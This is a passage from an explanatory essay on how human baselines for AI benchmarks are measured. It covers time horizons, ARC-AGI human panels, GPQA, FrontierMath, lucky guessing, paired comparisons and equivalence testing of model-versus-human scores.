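GPT-5.4's answers are the same in every row, yet its horizon rises 40-fold, while the average human time rises only about 12-fold. The horizon rises more because it depends mostly on the hardest problems, where the gap between the first and fiftieth solvers seems to be widest. Claude ranks ahead of Gemini when up to ten solvers count, but behind it when 20 or 50 do.

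None of the rows gives the time of a typical capable person. The clock starts when the site publishes the problem, so someone who starts a day later has a recorded time of more than 24 hours. Holmes and Schmitt chose to count five solvers as a compromise, because counting more would include more of these late starters and counting fewer would leave only the fastest of a large crowd. They suggest that the resulting horizons are probably lower bounds on what a properly timed panel would give, if at least five capable people start each problem promptly. They also warn that some of the fastest users may have had help from AI, which would make the human times too short.

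The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Holmes and Schmitt tried a simpler formula in which a model has the same chance of making a mistake that makes it fail in each hour of human solve time, so its success rate halves each time the solve time increases by a fixed amount. For GPT-5.4, that amount is 4.07 hours. This formula and METR's agree closely on short problems, and both predict that success falls to 80% at 1.3 or 1.4 hours. For a problem that takes people 24 hours, the simpler formula predicts 2% success and METR's predicts 11%. Finding out which formula is more accurate would require a large number of very long problems.

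Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time into six groups and averaged the success rates in each. The simpler formula fits these averages well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.92 across 22 AI systems. Averaging removes the differences between problems that take humans a similar time, so human time could still be a poor guide to any individual problem.

### Do models think for longer on the same problems as people?

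A model's counterpart to human solve time is the amount of text it generates before answering, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that a machine's search for a proof grows much faster than a person's as problems get harder. To test a version of this idea, Holmes and Schmitt fitted

$$t_{\text{machine}} = a \cdot t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

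where $t_{\text{machine}}$ is the number of tokens a model spends per correct answer, including those spent on failed attempts. An exponent $b$ above 1 would mean that the model's effort grows faster than people's.

For 20 of the 25 AI systems, $b$ was below 1. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so the model uses about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. On logarithmic scales, human time accounted for 54% of the variation in GPT-5.4's token use, but only 9% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The strongest models tend to generate more tokens on problems that take people longer, though there are many exceptions.

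The calculation includes only problems that a model solved in at least half its attempts, so it doesn't show that models cope better than people as problems get harder. Varying that cut-off moved GPT-5.4's exponent between 0.51 and 0.75, always below 1.

Models may also waste effort on easy problems. If a model needs 2,000 tokens for an easy problem and 20,000 for a hard one, but spends another 10,000 on unnecessary checking each time, the recorded counts are 12,000 and 30,000. The ratio shrinks from 10 to 2.5, much as fixed overhead shrinks the ratio between human solve times.

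People and models also spend their time on different parts of a problem. Holmes and Schmitt describe a hypothetical problem that takes a person 30 minutes of mathematical thought and two hours of programming, while a model takes 45 minutes on the mathematics and 15 on the programming. Total human time is a poor guide to how hard this problem is for the model, because most of that time goes to programming, which is easy for models.

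The median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so a long chain of reasoning isn't a sign of a right answer either. Failed attempts are longer partly because models fail more often on hard problems, where they also generate more tokens.

### Other kinds of task

When METR applied the method outside software, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. We therefore can't use a model's programming horizon to predict how it will do on other work that takes people equally long.

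In some domains, human solve time barely predicts whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation on questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of workplace tasks. When the relationship is this weak, a 50% time horizon means little, because the model's success rate is much the same on tasks far shorter or longer than the horizon.

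### Inferring human time from models' results

BRIDGE, the method that estimates human times from models' results, relies on this relationship running in reverse. To convert a task's difficulty for models, $b$, into human time, $h$, Liu and colleagues fit a straight line to METR's timed tasks:

$$\log h = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

On METR's tasks the line has an $R^2$ of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

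Liu and colleagues checked the estimates against real solve times on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems. They found that 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the time of the first team to solve the problem. This is evidence that the conversion can carry over to another benchmark. But first-solve times are much shorter than typical ones, and the check left out every problem that no model had solved. The $R^2$ was only 0.45, so the estimates are better for judging roughly how long a problem took people than for predicting which problems took longer.

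BRIDGE's estimates of human time aren't independent evidence of how long people take. If two tasks are equally hard for models, BRIDGE gives them the same human time, even if one takes people five minutes and the other an hour.

The same problem affects the growth rate. Liu and colleagues find that time horizons double about every six months and present this as independent support for METR's estimate of seven months. Some of their data on models is new, but they use METR's conversion into hours. If METR overstated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, both growth rates would be too high.

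Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is a problem for BRIDGE. If tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, models' results can't be used to estimate where in that range a task belongs. A straight line still gives a specific time for each task, which could be wrong by a factor of up to 15. Many reasoning questions fall in this range, and finding out how long they take people requires timing people.

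## How far can a few annotators reveal the human ceiling?

A small panel may include nobody who can reach the human ceiling. The ceiling is also lower for one person working alone for an hour than for a team with a week. Researchers can use any of six human scores to estimate it.

| Estimate | Usual error | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy | Too low | It includes people who lacked the skill, time or motivation |
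| Majority-vote accuracy | Too low for a team, sometimes too high for one person | The vote overrules a lone correct answer, but also cancels individual slips |
| Best individual score | Either way | The most able people are probably not on the panel, but its top scorer was probably lucky |
| Solved-by-anyone rate | Usually too high for one person, either way for a team | It counts lucky guesses and pools different people's strengths, but misses questions that someone else could solve |
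| Score of experts with ample time | Somewhat too low | Better experts may exist, and few studies give them as long as they want |
| Score of a team that confers | Somewhat too low | Members may give in to a confident colleague who is wrong |

The errors in the last two rows can go the other way if the experts helped to write the test.

### Lucky guesses and lucky annotators

If five people who don't know the answer guess at random on a four-option question, the chance that all five are wrong is $0.75^5$, or 24%, so their solved-by-anyone rate is 76%. Ten guessers would reach 94%.

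Real annotators know some of the answers. Suppose all five know the same half of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their solved-by-anyone rate would be 88%, even though they know only 50% of the answers. Researchers can require at least two correct answers before counting a question as solved, but two or more of the five will still guess correctly on 37% of the questions that nobody knows. Requiring three correct answers reduces this to 10%, but it also excludes questions that only one or two people can really solve. It's better to use questions with open-ended answers, which people can rarely guess.

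Luck tends to inflate the best individual score. If five people each have a true accuracy of 80% and answer 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the best annotator is expected to score about 85%. The expected top score would be 87.5% with twenty people, but only 81.5% with five people and 1,000 questions.

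The top scorer usually has some real advantage as well. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around 80%, the top scorer of five will average about 87.4% on 100 questions, but that person's true accuracy will average about 84.5%. Researchers can remove this bias by picking the top scorer on half of the questions and measuring that person's accuracy on the other half.

### ARC-AGI-1 and two very different human scores

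The ARC-AGI benchmarks have the best-documented human testing of any reasoning tests. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Guessing is hopeless because even a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways.

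Two people tried the 100 original private evaluation tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that they scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. Little is publicly known about who they were.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers across all 800 public tasks. In the final design, each worker received five random tasks. About ten or eleven people tried each task. Workers had three attempts per task and learned after each one whether it was right.

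| | Training set, average | Training set, solved by anyone | Evaluation set, average | Evaluation set, solved by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| After two attempts | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| After three attempts | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The people and their motivation probably explain the difference between 64% and 98% better than the tasks do. Workers earned $10 for taking part, with a possible bonus of $1, so they had little reason to spend half an hour on a hard task. Chollet's team says the private tasks have generally proved harder than the public evaluation tasks, so the two testers scored much higher on what seems to be the harder set.

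About a quarter of the workers on the evaluation set also dropped out before finishing. The average would have been 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but even 68.9% is far below 97%.

Individual scores varied widely around the 64.2% average. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance of solving each task, about 11% of people would solve five out of five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Instead, 33.8% of workers solved every evaluation task they tried and 16.7% solved none. Some had tried only one or two tasks before quitting, which makes a perfect or zero score more likely. But the spread is so wide that a sizeable minority of ordinary online workers must be much better at these tasks than average.

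The solved-by-anyone rate of 98.8% shows that nearly every task is within reach of someone in a group of about ten. It is unusually good evidence because a worker can't get a grid right by blind guessing. But no worker tried more than a few tasks, so the rate doesn't show that any one person could solve 98.8% of them. The evidence for that comes from the two private testers.

Nobody solved the remaining five evaluation tasks, but some people may still be able to. If a quarter of workers could solve a task, ten randomly chosen workers would all fail about 6% of the time. LeGris and colleagues make the same point, and expect the share of tasks solved by at least one person to rise with 1,000 people per task or unlimited attempts.

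They present their average as a measure of how a paid online worker "will typically do at the given pay rate", not of what people can do in principle.

### ARC-AGI-2 and a human score of 100%

The second version has harder tasks, which often combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports in-person tests of candidate tasks on 407 members of the public. Participants got $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts were correct.

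A task remained eligible only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the tested tasks had more than one test grid. Among the eligible tasks, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when each task counts equally.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, lists the "human panel" at 100%. This is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, after the foundation removed all the tasks that fell short of that standard. The figure shows that the remaining tasks are solvable. But it would have been 100% even if people had found most of the candidate tasks impossible, so it can't be used to estimate how a person would score on the test.

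*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the 98% listed for the first version was one real person's score, so readers may conclude that the second version is slightly easier for people. The post estimates from a chart that an average of 4.8 people solved each of the 120 semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models. With nine or ten people attempting each task, the average person would score about 53% or less. The 66% and 75% figures are higher because they also include easier training tasks.

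The post adds that some tasks may have passed by chance. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, at least two will succeed about 26% of the time. A task that half of people can solve passes 98% of the time. The rule therefore screens out most very hard tasks, but not all. The post reports over 300 tested tasks that fewer than two people solved, so there were many hard candidates.

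An average near 50% may mean that the tasks are well designed but difficult, or that some have several equally good answers, in which case even a perfect solver would often miss the official one. The post leaned towards the first explanation but still predicted that no AI system would score above 95%.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026. Test-takers get two guesses, so if a task had three equally good answers, even a perfect solver would succeed only two-thirds of the time. A score of 95.8% suggests that at most about one task in eight is this ambiguous, unless models have learned the task writers' preferences from the many public examples. Most of the human failures were therefore probably real failures to find the rule. Some may have occurred because the pay rewarded people for leaving a hard task for an easier one.

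GPT-6.2 is thus about four points below the "human panel" and more than forty above the estimated average person. We can't tell from either figure whether any individual is better than the model, because no one person achieved the panel's score and some people may score well above the average.

### How ARC-AGI-3 chooses its human reference

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, scores models on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only those games that at least two people completed on first sight. It sent the other games back to their developers for changes. The final benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public.

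For each level of a game, the human reference is the upper-median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If five people complete it, this is the third-lowest count. If four do, it's also the third-lowest, the worse of the two middle values. A model that takes $a$ actions where the human reference is $h$ gets a level score of

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

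An uncompleted level scores zero. Banwait (2026) gives this formula in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow up to 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, and the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model matches the human reference on the first three levels, takes 20 actions instead of 10 on the fourth, and fails the fifth. The fourth level scores $(10/20)^2$, or 25%, and the game score is

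$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25 + 5 \times 0}{15} = 46.7\%$$

The benchmark score is the average over all games.

At the launch in March 2026, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. That is closer to a ceiling but depends heavily on luck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level on which an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. Each level score was also capped at 100%, so a player who was far ahead on every level but one still ended up below 100%. On 14 April, the foundation switched to the median and raised the cap to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

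The change raised scores by only about half a point, because models scored below 1% at the time. But a score of 100% now means roughly matching a typical player among those who finished, where before it meant roughly matching the second-best player.

The "median human" can represent different levels of skill in different games because the reference for a game's last level includes only players who finished. In the public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, so the reference for its last level is the sixth-best of ten. Only two of 14 finished bp35, so the reference for its last level is the slower of those two, who still did better than 85% of the players.

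On an online forum, momom2 argues that these rules guarantee a high human score, penalize anything below it and hide anything above it, and adds that the paper gives no average human score. This is largely right, because human play sets the 100% mark by definition and most attempts at the public games would fall short of it. The post also likens the method to p-hacking, or searching for an analysis that gives the desired result. That goes too far, because ARC Prize publishes its rules and its replays of the public games, so anyone can work out the 42%.

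### Models on ARC-AGI-3

The best model at launch scored 0.5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By late November, GPT-6.2 was at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

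Astra took fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that it plays these games more efficiently than typical successful players, but not that it beats the best people, because the score has a cap and the reference is a median.

ARC Prize also records a "best first-run playthrough", which is closer to a ceiling. It adds up the fewest actions anyone needed on each level. But those minimums can come from different people, so the total overstates human performance in the same way as a solved-by-anyone rate. It may be that no single player came close to it over a whole game. A fairer test would compare Astra with the best individual players on games that researchers had not used to identify them.

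### Benchmarks that report several human scores

Some benchmarks report more than one estimate of human performance, and the estimates can differ widely. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks from 2022, gives both the average and the best score of its human raters. On 23 of its hardest tasks, known as BIG-Bench Hard, the average rater scored 67.7% and the best 94.4%. OpenAI's Codex scored 73.9% when prompted to reason step by step, above the average rater but about 20 points below the best.

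The best-rater figure averages the top score on each task, and the top scorer can be a different person each time. So it's too high as an estimate of what one person could score on all 23 tasks, especially if each rater answered few questions. It may be about right, or even too low, as an estimate of what specialists could do if each took the task that suited them.

On GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled non-experts, who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields, scored 34% despite spending over half an hour per question with full web access. The questions have four options, so the non-experts did only nine points better than guessing. Giving such non-experts more time would probably not have brought the estimate much closer to the human ceiling.

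The expert score rises to 74% if we discount clear mistakes that the experts recognised when they saw the answer. This is a reasonable estimate of what careful experts could do, though a little high, because it's easier to recognise a mistake after seeing the answer than to avoid it.

GPQA also shows how selection raises a human score. Its most-used part, the Diamond set, mainly contains questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. Those checkers scored about 81% on it. Experts with doctorates whom OpenAI later recruited scored about 70%. The groups may have differed in skill or effort, but we should expect a drop when new people answer questions that researchers chose partly because earlier people got them right.

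In 2025, about 40 mathematicians and students competed in eight teams on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the eight teams combined.

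Even the combined score is far below the human ceiling. A mathematician wrote each problem and its solution, so people with enough time and the right specialism can solve nearly all of them. The teams had about 12 minutes per problem, although members could divide the problems among themselves. The share of problems solved by at least one person or team can therefore greatly underestimate the ceiling when time is short and guessing is difficult. Models have since far exceeded the contest scores, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

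### Is a high human score an upper bound?

Researchers sometimes treat the score of a few careful annotators as an upper bound for models or for people. *OmniSpatial* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about images, reports a human score of 92.63%, while the best models scored about 56%. Six trained annotators, initially the researchers themselves, labelled the questions.

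The figure is high, but the human ceiling could be higher, because a human score that doesn't depend on lucky guesses is only a lower bound. If the figure is an average over several people, at least one of them did as well or better.

The scores for different kinds of question support the same conclusion. People got 98.5% on questions about a scene from the viewer's own position but 85.9% on geometric reasoning, such as how shapes fold or rotate. Some of the benchmark's spatial logic questions come from published tests of spatial ability, and people who are good at such tests would probably score above 85.9%.

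Calling a score an upper bound requires evidence that nobody could do better, for example because the answer key has errors or the images don't contain enough information. Without such evidence, "human score" is the accurate label.

### Getting closer to the ceiling

More time helps most when annotators are still making progress as time runs out. The simplest check is to record how many questions they have solved after one, two and four hours. If the number is still rising at the end, as it probably was in the FrontierMath contest, the score is well below the ceiling. The pay also has to make the hard tasks worth that time, because they matter most for estimating a ceiling.

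People who misunderstand a problem often correct themselves if they keep working on it. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3's public games. The players settled on a wrong rule 15 times and corrected it in 11 of those cases. However, the published data include only completed games, so they leave out people who never found their mistake.

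On H-ARC's evaluation tasks, a second attempt raised average accuracy by 12.4 points and a third raised it by another 4.0. Much of the gap between a first-attempt score and the ceiling was therefore due to slips or a wrong first idea. Allowing repeated attempts doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because someone who guesses on a four-option question and is told after each wrong answer will be right within three attempts 75% of the time.

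Discussion can lead a group to a correct answer that a majority vote would miss, because one person with a good argument can persuade the rest. In a 1998 study by the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil, students had to decide which cards to turn over to test a logical rule. Only 9% of students working alone chose correctly, compared with 75% of groups of five or six who talked it over. A majority vote among students working alone would almost never have been right. The benefit of discussion is probably smaller on questions where a correct answer is hard to recognise, such as a difficult medical diagnosis.

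Recruiting skilled people raises the score without relying on luck, provided that researchers select them on one test and measure them on another. Suppose 50 people from the earlier population, which has an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points, take a 100-question screening test. The top five will average about 91% on that test and about 87% on a new one. The 87% is an unbiased estimate of those five people's accuracy, and it is seven points closer to the ceiling than the population's average.

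Researchers can also plot how the solved-by-anyone rate grows as they add people. If $n$ people tried a question and $c$ of them solved it, the chance that a random group of $k$ of them includes at least one solver is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Averaging this over all questions gives one point on the curve. The table applies the formula to ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games and compares the result with pure guessing on four-option questions.

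| People in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ARC-AGI-3 games completed by someone | 45% | 68% | 81% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Four-option questions that someone guesses correctly | 25% | 44% | 58% | 76% | 94% |

A researcher with only three annotators would have concluded that people can complete about 81% of these games, but the full data show that they can complete all of them. The curve was still rising steeply at three annotators, which would have been a sign that three were too few.

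A flattening curve is weaker evidence than a climbing one. The curve for the games had to approach 100%, because ARC Prize removed games that fewer than two people completed. The guessing curve also approaches 100%, without any skill. A curve that levels off at 70% would show only that more people of the same kind, under the same conditions, would add little. For example, the curve for GPQA's skilled non-experts might level off far below a single expert's score.

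## How do you tell whether a model matches people?

The most precise way to compare a model with people is to give both the same questions and look at those that only one of them gets right. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't favour either.

Suppose a panel of annotators and a model answer the same 200 questions, and the panel's majority vote counts as the human answer.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
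|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 160 | 14 | 174 |
| **People wrong** | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| **Total** | 178 | 22 | 200 |

People score 87% and the model scores 89%. The 2-point lead comes entirely from the 32 questions on which their results differ, because the model won 18 of those and people won 14. If people alone are right on $b$ of $n$ questions and the model alone is right on $c$, the model's lead is $(c-b)/n$ and its standard error is

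$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

In this example the standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +7.5 points.

Statisticians call this a paired comparison. If people and the model had answered separate random samples of 200 questions each, the interval would have been plus or minus 6.4 points instead of 5.5, and each sample would have needed about 264 questions to narrow it to 5.5. Pairing helps because people and models tend to miss some of the same questions. Here they both missed the same 8 questions, and we would expect about 3 if their mistakes were unrelated.

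The method also works for average individual accuracy. The difference for each question is the share of the model's runs that were right minus the share of annotators who were right. The average of these differences is the model's lead, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is its standard error.

Researchers need the results on each question, not just the totals, to compare a model with people. If people answered only a subset of the questions, researchers can also score the model on that subset without extra work.

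### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

The interval includes zero, so the model's lead isn't statistically significant. McNemar's test, which uses only the 32 questions that either people or the model got right, but not both, leads to the same conclusion. If people and the model were equally likely to get each of those questions right, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 14 would occur about 60% of the time.

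The same interval is consistent with a model that is 3 points worse than people or 7 points better, so it doesn't show that the model matches them. A real difference is also easier to miss on a smaller test. Suppose there are only 20 questions, and people get 18 right while the model gets 14. If people alone are right on five questions and the model alone on one, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.22, so the 20-point gap is not statistically significant. Treating such a result as a tie would make it possible to get a tie just by keeping the test short.

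Equivalence testing requires evidence that any difference is small. Before seeing the results, researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will count as no difference. With a margin of 5 points, they have to show that the model is neither more than 5 points worse than people nor more than 5 points better. The usual procedure allows a 5% risk of error on each side, which means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

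In the example, the 90% interval runs from −2.6 to +6.6. The lower end is above −5, which is evidence that the model is no more than 5 points worse than the panel, a result statisticians call non-inferiority. But the upper end is above +5, so the researchers haven't shown that the two are equivalent. They haven't shown that the model is better either, because the interval includes zero.

A larger test with the same proportions in each cell would support stronger conclusions.

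| Questions | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −3.5 to +7.5 | −2.6 to +6.6 | Model no more than 5 points worse |
| 600 | −1.2 to +5.2 | −0.7 to +4.7 | Equivalent |
| 2,000 | +0.2 to +3.8 | +0.5 to +3.5 | Equivalent, and slightly better |

The last row describes a lead that is real but too small to matter by the standard the researchers chose.

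Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the data, because they can often get the answer they want by choosing it afterward. With a margin of 7 points, for example, the original 200 questions would have been enough to call the model equivalent. The right margin also depends on how accurate people are. If people score 87%, a model 5 points worse makes 18 mistakes per hundred questions instead of 13. If they score 98%, it makes 7 instead of 2, which is three and a half times as many.

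Most human baselines have too few questions to show that a model matches people. Suppose a model and people are equally accurate but differ on 16% of questions, as in the example. With 200 questions, researchers would have about a one-in-ten chance of showing that the two accuracies are within 5 percentage points of each other. For an 80% chance, they would need about 550 questions, or about 3,400 if the margin were 2 points.

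Like the intervals for a single score, these intervals apply only to the annotators who took part. If the accuracy of panels recruited in the same way had a standard deviation of 4 points, the 90% interval for panels in general would run from about −6 to +10, and the researchers could no longer rule out that the model is more than 5 points worse. They can't estimate that standard deviation from one panel.

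Matching people also means little if they barely agree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can do the work of human annotators. The researchers tried 45 combinations of models and prompts on 300 items with a trusted answer key, on which the average annotator was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But when people agree very little, even a model whose answers carry no information can pass, so the researchers recommend using the test only where agreement between annotators is at least 0.2.

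### The same average with different mistakes

Suppose researchers sort a benchmark into three equal bands of difficulty and get these scores.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 90% | 60% | 83% |
| Model | 92% | 85% | 72% | 83% |

The averages are identical, so an equivalence test on the overall score would not detect that people and the model fail on different questions. The model makes eight times as many mistakes as people on the easy questions and fewer on the hard ones. In a job where 80% of the questions were easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, people would get about 96% right and the model 90%. If 70% were hard and only 10% easy, the model would get 77% right and people 70%.

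Scores for separate bands are also less precise. With 100 questions per band and no pairing, the margin of error would be about 13 points for the model's 12-point lead on the hard band and about 6 points for its 7-point deficit on the easy band.

### Who decides which questions are hard?

Researchers have several ways to sort questions by difficulty, and the choice can change which side seems to cope better with hard ones.

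| Basis for the bands | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of the program that generates the questions, such as the size of a maze | Nobody's answers affect the bands | A higher setting may not make a question harder for people |
| Human solve time | Reflects the amount of work | Slow questions aren't always hard, and times depend on who did the work |
| Human accuracy | Directly measures what people find hard | Needs several answers per question, from people whose scores don't count in the comparison |
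| Model accuracy | Cheap, since models can answer every question many times | Makes models look worse on the hard band, especially those that defined it |

Grouping questions by human accuracy can create large differences in apparent difficulty by chance alone. Suppose all questions are equally hard, and five annotators each have an 80% chance of getting any of them right. All five will be right on about a third of the questions, four on 41%, and three or fewer on the remaining 26%. If researchers call these groups easy, medium and hard, the same annotators score 100%, 80% and 55% on them.

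A model that is right 80% of the time on every question would score 80% in each band. It would seem to lose to people by 20 points on easy questions and beat them by 25 on hard ones, even though neither the questions nor the test-takers differ. The previous table shows a similar pattern, with the model doing worse than people on the easy band and better on the hard one, so readers of such a table should check whose answers defined the bands.

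Researchers can fix this problem by using one group of annotators to define the bands and scoring a separate group. In this example, the new group would average 80% in all three bands. If there aren't enough people for two groups, researchers can score each annotator on bands based only on the other annotators' answers, though with three annotators that leaves just two people to judge each question's difficulty.

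Using separate annotators removes the effect of luck, but some asymmetry remains. Questions that one group of people finds hard will usually be hard for another group too, while a model may struggle with different ones. If it does, people's scores will fall more steeply than the model's as the bands get harder. If researchers used models to define difficulty instead, the models' scores would usually fall more steeply. The scores of 60% and 72% therefore support only the claim that the model does better than people on questions that people find hard, rather than on hard questions in general.

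A generator's settings avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's answers. *LONGREASONARENA* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses programming puzzles that the test-taker has to work through without running the program, and measures difficulty by the number of lines of code a computer executes to solve each one. Level 1 covers 100 to 10,000 lines, Level 2 goes up to 100,000 and Level 3 up to a million. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the expected number of steps, with an $R^2$ above 0.96.

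Even this count can overstate a puzzle's difficulty. One puzzle asks for all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. If there are none, the program has to check every combination, but a model can try a few and guess that no solution exists. To remove such puzzles, Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 five Level 3 versions of each puzzle and discarded any on which either model got all five right. The benchmark's difficulty therefore depends partly on those two models' accuracy, and their Level 3 scores of 27.8% and 17.6% are probably lower than they would be without this filter.

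### When people answered only the easy questions

Human data often cover only the easier levels of a benchmark, because hard questions take people longer and cost more. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand spatial relations that stay the same under bending and stretching, such as whether a rope is knotted or which sheep are inside a fence. Eight types of task are questions about a picture, and five require planning a series of moves, such as rotating pipes until they all connect. For each type, a program generates 150 Easy and 150 Hard examples, setting the level by varying things like the number of walls in a maze.

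Five professional annotators tested an earlier release of the benchmark, which then became the Easy level. They gave one answer per example, so the human score doesn't involve voting.

| | People, Easy | GPT-6 Astra, Easy | GPT-6 Astra, Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 94.2% | 76.3% | 59.5% |
| Planning | 99.9% | 81.9% | 49.8% |

On the Easy level, people lead by 18 points on both kinds of task. This comparison is sound because people and models had the same questions and instructions. But the chart at the start of the paper plots people's Easy scores alongside models' scores for both levels. The caption explains this, and the paper gives the matched scores elsewhere. Comparing the unmatched scores would put the human lead at 35 points on reasoning and 50 on planning.

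The Easy and Hard levels are equal in size, so GPT-6 Astra's Hard scores must be about 43% on reasoning and 18% on planning. Nobody knows how people would score on the Hard level. If more walls and larger grids make the tasks harder for people too, they would probably score no higher than on the Easy level, but the Easy scores don't show how much lower they might score.

A drop in a model's score on harder puzzles is a poor guide to how far people's scores would fall. GPT-6 Astra matches people on the Easy version of the pipe task, where people solved nearly everything. Its score for both levels together is 54.7%, so it solved only about 10% of the Hard puzzles. People might also fail on a larger grid, or they might just need longer to trace the pipes. Their near-perfect Easy scores are consistent with both, because a test that is too easy for people doesn't measure how close they were to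 their limit.

The annotators' ceiling on the Hard level could still be high. The generators check that each puzzle has a solution, so someone with plenty of time and a pencil might solve most of them. Testing this would require giving people the Hard examples.

LongReasonArena has much less human data. Seven computer science students volunteered to answer a total of 20 randomly chosen Level 1 questions. They could search for solutions and use computational tools but couldn't run code that solved the whole problem. They averaged 75% and took about four minutes per question, by their own timing.

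If each question was answered once, the Wilson interval for the human score runs from about 53% to 89%. GPT-5's score of 84.2% on Level 1 lies inside that interval, as do the scores of seven of the other 13 models. The human score is therefore too imprecise to rank people against most of these models, and the students' tools make the comparison even less exact. The models' scores are much less uncertain. When Ding and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-8B on Level 1 eight times, it scored between 47.8% and 50.6%. The evidence does support their modest conclusion that the benchmark is a challenge for people with relevant knowledge.

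The times also suggest that the students didn't trace every line as a computer does. The median Level 1 question takes 1,197 lines of execution, so tracing them all in four minutes would mean getting through about five lines a second. The students must have found shortcuts, so the line count doesn't directly measure how much work a question takes a person.

The students' 75% accuracy on Level 1 can't predict their scores on harder levels, because we don't know how their accuracy changes with length. The median Level 2 question takes 30,683 lines. Students would score less than 0.1% on Level 2 if they made slips at a constant rate per line, but still 75% if their shortcuts worked equally well on longer inputs. Testing people on a few questions from each level would narrow that range far more than adding hundreds of Level 1 questions. GPT-5's 27.8% on Level 3 is evidence that the model struggles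 with very long reasoning, but not that people would do better.

### Nine people and a crossed-out claim

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. Its creators designed it so that people with only high-school knowledge outscore the best models. The human score of 83.7% comes from nine people.

The website used to say that this score beat every model tested, including the best at the time, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. That claim is now crossed out, as are the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's subtitle, presumably because a newer model has scored above 83.7%.

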